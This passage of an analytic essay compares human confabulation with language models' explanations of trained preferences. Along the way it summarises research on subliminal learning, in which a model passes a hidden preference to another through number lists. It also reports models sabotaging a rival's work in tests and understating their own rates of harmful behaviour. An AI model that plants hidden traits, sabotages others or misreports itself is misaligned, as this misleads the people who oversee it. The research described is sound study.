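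The model's early reports were better when the researchers let it write out its reasoning first, although they tried this in only one training run. Perhaps it used the reasoning to make a few hypothetical choices and work out the weights from them. A person who has never thought about what they want from a flat could do the same.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on correct self-reports led to "causal bypass", in which the report doesn't depend on the internal state it describes. Intervening on the model's internal activity during training reduced the problem. A model's reports can therefore correlate more closely with its preferences after training without the model having better access to them. Plunkett and colleagues tested their models on characters whose weights they had not trained the models to report,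 which rules out memorised answers but not every kind of bypass.

### A favourite animal learned from lists of numbers

Anyone who read enough of Macbeth's choices could work out that he likes high ceilings. Cloud and colleagues (2025) created preferences that nobody could find by reading the training examples. They had a "teacher" model with a favourite animal write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists. The student then named that animal as its own favourite more often, an effect researchers call subliminal learning.

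*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) prints the prompts from an experiment of this kind. The teacher model is told, for example, that it absolutely loves owls and thinks about them all the time. It is then given a few numbers, such as 988, 86, 218, 192 and 483, and asked for up to ten more.

The effect has held up in later work, but its size varies. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general result for number lists in the model Qwen2.5-7B, though some figures differed. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teachers paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals. Students trained on a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases named dolphins more often, by 19.1 percentage points. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles but less than 3 for elephants and wolves, and there was no reliable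 effect for owls.

To measure the preference, researchers ask questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word." These questions leave no room for a reason, and nobody seems to have published the results of asking a student model why it likes the animal. Researchers have therefore planted a cause that the model can't report, but they have no stated reason to compare with it.

Asked why it loves owls, a teacher model could correctly answer that its instructions tell it to. The student model has never seen those instructions, and showing it the number lists again probably wouldn't help, because a reader would see only numbers. If it said that owls are wise and fly silently, it would be giving reasons that appear nowhere in the lists.

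Researchers could ask a student to explain its preference for owls, and ask an untrained copy of the same model why someone might like them. If both gave the same reasons, the student would probably be relying on what people generally say about owls. Researchers should also ask both copies to describe owls, without mentioning favourites, because the lists may have made the student associate owls more strongly with wisdom. If so, "they're wise" could be part of the real reason it now names them, as brightness might have been for Sylvia.

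### Reasons taught along with the preference

Researchers have asked models to explain a trained preference for cheese. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained three copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on different versions of a constitution, a document that sets out how a model should behave. Each version told the model to prefer six cheeses common in America to six European ones, and to favour America. But the versions differed in the reason they gave:

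- **Bare rules** gave no reason.
- **Assigned rules** said that the preferences were rules, and that "My constitution says so" was a complete answer to anyone who asked why.
- **Value-grounded rules** derived the preferences from loyalty to America, so that choosing an American cheese supports American producers.

The researchers asked each model 360 questions about cheeses and 600 about companies, and followed each with a question such as "Why?". All three models almost always picked the cheese or company they had learned to prefer, which the original model rarely picked. Their explanations matched their training. The assigned-rules model cited its constitution, and the value-grounded model cited benefits to America. The bare-rules model mostly gave other reasons, though by the end of training it also cited benefits to America when it picked an American company.

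In one printed example, the bare-rules model recommended Monterey Jack over Époisses, saying it was a fan of the cheese, which it described as mild, lightly sharp and one that "melts beautifully". Training produced this preference, but the bare-rules constitution told the model not to treat taste or texture as grounds for a preference, so the reason probably came from what people write about cheese, much as Claude's account of how it adds seems to have come from schoolbook arithmetic. Brie is also mild and melts well, yet the model had learned to dislike Brie de Meaux. The man who blames the texture of mussels but enjoys squid gives a reason with the same weakness.

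This is only one answer, however, and it came in the same conversation as the recommendation. The model had praised the way Monterey Jack melts before anyone asked why, so it may have been repeating itself. "I'm a fan" is also true in the sense that the model reliably picks that cheese.

The other two models were reciting a reason they had learned. During the last stage of their training, another model checked their answers to "why?" and withheld the reward if they gave a reason that wasn't in their constitution. The answer "My constitution says so" is correct about where the preference came from, but the models would probably give the same answer if the researchers had produced the preference in some other way and kept the training on how to explain it. The correct answer is therefore poor evidence that a model can identify why it chose the cheese.

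Telling a model that the facts have changed could help show whether the reason it recites also affects its choices. According to the value-grounded constitution, the model would like a foreign cheese more if production moved to Wisconsin, while the assigned-rules constitution holds the preference fixed whatever the facts. If an experimenter told both models that Stilton now comes from Wisconsin and only the value-grounded model came to like it more, that model's stated reason would be at least partly true.

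There is some evidence that a taught reason can affect what a model prefers. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, affordability for one copy and loyalty to America for the other, and then trained both on identical conversations about cheese. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

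The documents alone could have taught these wider values, but models trained only on the documents showed them less strongly than models also trained on the conversations about cheese. The conversations therefore seem to have strengthened whichever value the model had learned as the explanation. If the affordability model attributes its preference for cream cheese over Brie to the lower price, that explanation may be both recited from its training text and correct. Reasons also seem to have changed what people chose in the poster experiment.

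Developers now deliberately teach models the reasons for the behaviour they want. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tries to explain the thinking behind its guidance so that Claude can understand it and ideally agree with it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations in situations where a model could reach a goal by unethical means, such as sabotaging a rival's work. Training on examples of the assistant behaving well reduced bad behaviour from 22% to 15%, and training on examples that also tended to include ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. This is good evidence that teaching reasons can improve behaviour, but the experiment didn't measure whether the models explained their own choices correctly.

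Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that a model might memorise the constitution and recite it without adopting its values. They found that models learned facts about the constitution better from documents than from conversations containing the same information. They suspect that such conversations can teach a model that the assistant makes things up when asked about these subjects. If they are right, a careless attempt to train a model to explain itself could teach it to confabulate.

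A model may also learn a style of justification from its training data. *Follow the Norm* (2026) describes a Llama model that appealed to honesty and professionalism in scenarios about nepotism and relationships. After researchers fine-tuned it on examples of people breaking social norms, its stated reasons shifted towards self-interest, a pattern already in the examples. The new reasons might describe what now drives its choices, or the model might have learned the choices and the justifications separately.

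### What an outsider could have predicted

A model might also describe itself correctly by guessing how models like it behave. Nisbett and Wilson tested for this in people by comparing their answers with those of outside observers, and researchers have done the same with models.

*Looking Inward* (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second could, though neither should have had a consistent advantage if both relied only on their training data. This held when pairs of models swapped roles, so a difference in capability can't explain it.

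*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an objection that the original researchers also recognised. A model could work out the answer it would give and then check that answer for the property the question asks about. If someone asks you to name a city in your head and say whether its name is short, you can think of Paris and say yes without knowing why Paris came to mind. A model that correctly predicts a property of its choice may therefore still be unable to explain that choice.

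*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes another objection, raised by Song and colleagues. They found that models are better at predicting other models that resemble them, and a model resembles itself most. After accounting for this similarity, they found that models had no further advantage in predicting themselves.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict their own more ordinary tendencies, such as how often they abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine sets of tests, counting versions with and without extended reasoning as separate models. They then asked each model to predict how its rate of each behaviour would vary between situations. The average correlation between predictions and behaviour was 0.04 when the models were given only a description of the situations,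 and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions.

Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" did at least as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Averaging the answers that other models gave about themselves did better, at 0.35. The researchers estimated that most of the reliable variation in some of the tests was specific to the individual model, so these results can't be explained by all the models behaving alike. The models seem to have been describing AI assistants in general rather than themselves.

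Asking about "you" changed the answers in one consistent way. On harmful behaviours, models that had only the description gave rates for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. The general question was about as informative and produced less flattering answers.

Plunkett's models did much better, perhaps because their preferences used random weights, which an outsider could not guess from general knowledge about AI assistants, and because fine-tuning had just taught them those preferences through thousands of examples. The tasks also differed, since Plunkett and colleagues asked about the weights in one particular choice, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates across many. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can represent a feature of a single answer while producing it, but that no single pass through the model contains its rate of behaviour across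 many situations.

Plunkett's comparison with the original models still doesn't rule out that an outsider, such as another model trained on Macbeth's choices, could learn his weights and report them just as well. The existing data could help test this, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned from the same examples but neither matched the hidden weights exactly. Where the two models ended up with different weights, researchers could check whether GPT-4o's reports fit its own choices better than they fit GPT-4o-mini's.

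## Whether patients, healthy people and models are doing the same thing

Boswell preferred an experimenter he couldn't remember meeting, and a student model can prefer owls because of number lists it can't consult. Both have a preference but no usable record of its cause. The shoppers who chose between identical stockings hadn't forgotten anything, but if the stockings' position swayed them, they never noticed its influence.

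Patients, healthy people and models can all use a general ability to explain choices. People acquire it by growing up among others who explain themselves, and models acquire it by training on what people have written. It requires only the choice, the options and some idea of why people like things, so it works even when the true cause is unavailable. If their reasons come from this ability, the three groups have something important in common, and outsiders should be able to guess what they will say. Observers did guess what readers of the job application would say. Blandfort and Pawar's models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Nobody seems to have tested this with amnesic patients.

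### Interpreting oneself

The philosopher Peter Carruthers gives this kind of interpretation a much larger role. In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) compares four accounts of how people know their own attitudes, such as beliefs and desires. Three accept that people can introspect these attitudes. He defends the fourth, which says that people learn their own attitudes by using the same ability they use to work out what others are thinking. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, Carruthers (2011) calls this the interpretive sensory-access theory and attributes knowledge of one's own thoughts and of other people's to a single mental faculty.

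People can still know themselves better than they know others, because they have more evidence about themselves. They are directly aware of what they sense and imagine, and can use this to interpret themselves. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Carruthers's book *The Opacity of Mind* compares him to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who also thought the difference came from how much evidence people have.

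Nisbett and Wilson believed that people know what they feel and intend, and only infer the causes. On Carruthers's theory, a patient who says she likes a man because he has a kind face may first infer that she likes him, from a warm feeling and her own choice of photograph, and then infer why. Choice blindness fits this theory well, since a person who is handed a photograph as the one they chose has good evidence that they preferred it.

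The main objection is that such mistakes show only that people sometimes interpret themselves. They might introspect their attitudes most of the time and interpret only when introspection fails. For example, a woman sitting alone can realise that she doesn't want to go to a party, although she has done nothing that an observer could interpret. Carruthers can reply that she is interpreting her feelings and inner speech. But if any passing feeling counts as evidence, it is hard to describe a case that would refute his theory. Support for it must then come from its predictions, and Rimkevičius (2020) notes in *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge* that Carruthers does claim it makes new ones.

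Carruthers's theory may fit some models less well than it fits people. Plunkett's models reported preferences with some accuracy when their context contained no earlier choices to interpret. Even if they had only learned facts about Macbeth, they weren't inferring these preferences from their own behaviour, as an observer would. A model could therefore have more direct access to some of its preferences than Carruthers thinks people have.

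### Lost episodes, sincerity and training

The cases differ, though not every difference separates people from machines. The Korsakoff patients heard about the good man and the bad man, reacted to them, and then lost the memory, whereas fine-tuning may involve no episode that a model experiences and could later forget.

The difference matters because a person can keep a fragment of a lost episode, as Claparède's patient seems to have kept the idea of a hidden pin. But if Pine's participants really didn't see the masked characters, they had no experience of them to forget. A model with a fine-tuned preference is closer to these participants than to an amnesic patient, although it may be able to recite some of its training text.

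We normally presume that a patient's answer is sincere, because she has little to gain from making it up and often acts as if it were true. Sincerity means saying what one believes, and it is unclear whether a model has beliefs in the required sense. A model may also produce a reason just because training rewarded answers that people liked.

An experimenter could check whether the stated reason fits the model's other choices. If the reason given for choosing Monterey Jack is that it melts well, the model should also tend to choose cheeses that melt well when all the options are American. If it doesn't, the reason probably isn't driving its choices. Failing this test wouldn't prove that the model was insincere, since a person who sincerely confabulates could fail it too. We can't assume that healthy people are sincere either, because eight of Grassi's participants said they had knowingly given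 reasons for a picture they hadn't chosen.

The patients and the model also differ in when they learned to give reasons. The Korsakoff patients had learned to explain their likes and dislikes long before they saw either photograph, so the biographies didn't teach them to do this. Khursheed's value-grounded model learned to prefer American cheeses and to cite loyalty to America as its reason in the same training.

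A child whose parents serve a dish every week and praise it as healthy may pick up the taste and the reason together, and later be unable to tell whether one depends on the other. Researchers can avoid this problem in models by training them only on choices, as Plunkett and colleagues first did. Those models are a better comparison with the patients than models also trained to give reasons.

### Whether a model's answer is an explanation at all

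Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that models don't explain their outputs at all. He defines an explanation as a statement grounded in how the model produced the output, for example in its training data, weights or internal activity. When a user asks a model to explain an answer, the model runs again and predicts more text, as it did the first time. Sarkar argues that if it has no access to information about the first run, its explanation can't reflect that run. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may improve the answer, but he thinks the explanation is still ungrounded.

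Sarkar calls these statements "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. He thinks even "rationalisation" implies more reflection than a model can do. His example of the danger is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and could be found in legal databases. Sarkar proposes that a chatbot asked to explain itself should first state that it can't, then offer arguments for and against its answer.

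Later experiments cast doubt on Sarkar's premise that models have no access to the relevant information. When Anthropic's researchers altered a model's activity from earlier in a conversation, they changed whether it accepted "bread" as a word it had meant to say, so its answer must have depended on that activity. Plunkett's results suggest that information in the weights can also affect what a model reports about its choices. But a report can depend on the right information and still be partly wrong, like the model's made-up story about why "bread" had come to mind. Sarkar's claim of impossibility therefore looks too strong, but his advice to check these explanations before trusting them still seems sound.

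Sarkar's standard would also exclude most of what people say about themselves. He concedes that people's explanations of human behaviour rarely mention psychological or neurological mechanisms, and that they work well enough in daily life. If a woman says she took a flat for its high ceilings, and she would have refused it with low ones, she has explained her choice without mentioning her brain. We can test a model's explanation in the same way, by changing the feature it cites and seeing whether its choice changes. Freedman and Toni did this, and changing the attributes that models named sometimes did change their choices.

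### "Hallucination" and "confabulation"

*LLMs confabulate not hallucinate* (2023) argues that "confabulation", a term from psychology, is a better word than the usual "hallucination" for errors such as a chatbot's invented court case. It compares models to split-brain patients and to amnesic patients who invent a plausible story instead of admitting that they don't know. *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* (2023) describes confabulations as ill-grounded memories, and says that models rely on statistical relationships among words instead of facts. It adds that the errors don't come from misperceiving the user's prompt.

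The argument has continued in medicine. In *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter in *NEJM AI*, Vannacci (2026) says that "hallucination" wrongly places the error in perception and that "confabulation" is the better term to borrow. He also proposes distinguishing ordinary from delusional confabulation, which he thinks would be useful in clinical settings.

The case against "hallucination" is fairly convincing, but the comparison with patients relies on a stereotype, because some patients admit when they are unsure or don't know. H.M., who was severely amnesic, admitted that he wasn't sure, and the split-brain patient Joe said he didn't know why he had drawn a saw. The contrast between statistics and facts is also too simple. When Claude named the capital of the state containing Dallas, it used an internal representation of Texas to reach Austin, which looks much like using a fact.

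United Nations University's *Concern around saying AI hallucinates* objects that "hallucination" makes a technical flaw seem human and obscures what is happening. The same objection applies to "confabulation", which also comes from human psychology. It may be more misleading, because it suggests that the speaker believes what they say.

This dispute mainly concerns false statements about the world. An invented court case resembles HW's claim that he had been married for four months, whereas an invented reason for a preference resembles the director's explanation of why he hired Tim. A developer could stop a chatbot from making up court cases without making it better at explaining why it recommends a cheese.

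The broad definition of confabulation, an ungrounded account given without intent to deceive, can cover models. But a model might lack intent to deceive because it has no intentions at all. The term would then still be accurate, but we would learn less from it than when it is applied to a patient, who is able to lie but isn't doing so.

### What a person gains from an ungrounded reason

A reason can be useful to the person who gives it even if it has nothing to do with the preference. Bortolotti argues that people who lack the true explanation usually don't realise that they lack it, so they cannot admit ignorance or give a better answer. Offering an explanation helps them to see themselves as competent and largely coherent. The truth might not do this as well, since the company director would be unlikely to feel more competent if he said that he had picked Tim out of prejudice. The drawback,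 according to Bortolotti, is that people often adopt further ill-grounded beliefs to fit their explanation.

Bortolotti's defence may excuse too much. In *Confabulation: good, bad, or inevitable?*, she discusses a victim of domestic violence who tells herself that her partner had too much to drink. Bortolotti suggests that this story preserves the woman's sense of agency, and that the woman will talk about her situation to people who may challenge her, because she thinks it is normal. The philosopher Elly Vintiadis replies that nobody is likely to challenge her in a society where men commonly beat women.

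Bortolotti and colleagues similarly argue that false beliefs about the past make patients with memory disorders less reliable about their own lives, but can also support their confidence and well-being. *False selves and fading selves* points out that losing memories of one's own life makes it harder to maintain a coherent sense of self. These patients may therefore need a story more than the director does.

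A patient who will forget her reason within minutes has less to gain or lose from it. She can't build many further beliefs or a lasting picture of herself on "he has a kind face", and if a listener corrects her, she will forget the correction too. She might keep a feeling of confidence from having answered fluently, as Boswell kept his liking for the kind experimenter, but nobody seems to have measured this.

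Some patients also know that their memory is poor, and can truthfully say, "I don't know why, I just like him," without seeming incoherent. Bortolotti's argument is therefore weaker for them than for the director, who doesn't know that anything is missing from his account.

A patient's invented reason may mislead other people more than it misleads her, because they remember what she said. Suppose she likes a visitor who brings her cigarettes against her doctor's advice. If she says she likes him for his kind face, a nurse who writes that down may never ask what he does on his visits.

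When a model invents a reason, it mostly helps or harms the user, since there is no good evidence that a model has self-confidence to protect. The reason stays in the context until the conversation ends, so the model can base further mistaken statements on it, and the user may believe them. After that the reason is gone, unless a memory feature has stored it, though it could return if a developer used the conversation to train a later model. Li and colleagues found that models can learn wider values from the reasons in their training, so an invented reason might eventually affect what a model chooses.

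### Learning from one's own reactions

In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) argues that people can learn something true from reasons they make up. He defines rationalising as acting first and then inventing the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational. People often go on to adopt these beliefs and desires. He compares people who rationalise to Jason Bourne, the film spy who has lost his memory and works out who he is from the skills he still has.

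An infant who crawls to a drop may pull back by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. An explanation that cited this belief would be false, but the belief is true, and an infant who adopts it can use it in new situations. Cushman thinks that instincts, social norms and habits all contain information of this kind, because evolution, culture and experience have shaped them. He calls rationalisation a useful fiction because it is wrong about the cause of an action but can improve later reasoning.

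Cushman also applies the idea to feelings whose origin a person has forgotten. People often know that they liked a restaurant or distrusted a colleague but can't recall why. He suggests that they can reconstruct the details that most likely explain the feeling. He describes this as approximate Bayesian inference, which combines how common each possible cause is with how well it would explain the evidence.

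Suppose an amnesic patient meets many people, half of whom treat her kindly. She ends up liking 80% of the kind ones and 20% of the others. If she finds that she likes a man, the probability that he was kind to her is

P(kind | liked) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

If she concluded that he had been good to her, she would be right four times in five. If only one person in ten were kind, the same conclusion would be right about 31% of the time.

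Cushman's argument therefore supports some reasons much better than others. A patient who says "He must have been good to me" is using her feeling as evidence about the past, whereas if she says "He has a kind face", she is ignoring that evidence and looking for a cause in the photograph. Even a conclusion about the past can mislead her if the feeling came from something irrelevant, as when Olson's participants came to prefer people who had merely been lucky.

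### What Cushman's critics say

Several commentators doubt that people rationalise as often as Cushman says. In one experiment he cites, researchers tricked people into believing they had unconsciously chosen one holiday destination over another. Dahl and Waltzer point out that ratings of the supposedly chosen place rose by only 0.08 on a six-point scale. They also dispute his claim that pregnant women in Fiji avoid certain seafood simply because it is taboo, since most of the women interviewed believed it could harm their babies. Stafford shares their doubts in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*.

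Cushman replies that the researchers assigned the holiday destinations at random, so people had nothing to learn from their supposed choice and a sensible person would hardly change their mind. This explains the small effect well, but it also means such experiments can't show that rationalising is useful. He accepts that the key question is still whether useful rationalising happens at all.

Others object that rationalising often makes people's reasoning worse. Ellis and Schwitzgebel imagine Dana, who receives $20 in change instead of $1 and justifies keeping it by saying that the cashier once sold her a damp newspaper. If someone refutes this reason, she will find another, since her real motive is the money. D'Cruz describes a scientist who dismisses criticism by telling herself that her colleagues can't follow her original ideas, and who may damage her career as a result. In response, Cushman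 distinguishes self-serving rationalisation, which makes a person look good, from self-benefitting rationalisation, which extracts information.

An amnesic patient has little reason to flatter herself about why she likes a stranger, so she may be a better candidate than Dana for the useful kind. Forgetting the reason also does less harm than it seems, because as long as the feeling remains, she can work out again tomorrow that the man has probably treated her well. Until she forgets that conclusion, she can use it to decide things she couldn't decide from liking alone, such as whether to trust him with a letter.

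Researchers could test this by asking some patients what a person they like has probably done, and asking others only whom they like. While they still remembered their answers, both groups would predict how that person would behave in a new situation. If Cushman is right, the first group should predict better. A third group could explain their liking by the person's face, which should improve their predictions less.

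Some of the proposed benefits are social and require a longer memory. Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka argue that rationalising mainly makes people more predictable, and so more attractive as partners. Pärnamets, Johansson and Hall (2020), in *Letting rationalizations out of the box*, also think Cushman neglects what happens between people. A friend can hold you to a reason you gave last week, but that reason can't constrain a patient who has forgotten it or a model in a new conversation. Their choices may still be predictable because the preference persists, even if they explain it differently each time.

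A model could learn something true from its own tendencies if its training gave them a sensible basis. For example, a model rewarded for refusing certain requests because they were dangerous might correctly infer the danger from its tendency to refuse. The student model's liking for owls contains no such information, because it came from another model's numbers rather than from anything about owls. Macbeth's taste in flats is also uninformative, because Plunkett and colleagues drew his weights at random.

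Users can test for themselves whether a reason matters. If a model recommends Monterey Jack as the best choice because it melts well, the user can reply that they plan to eat the cheese cold. If the model then recommends the same cheese for its mildness, and switches to its price when the user asks for something stronger, it is behaving like Dana with the $20. Each reason may be true of the cheese and still useful to the user, but arguing with the reasons is unlikely to change the recommendation.
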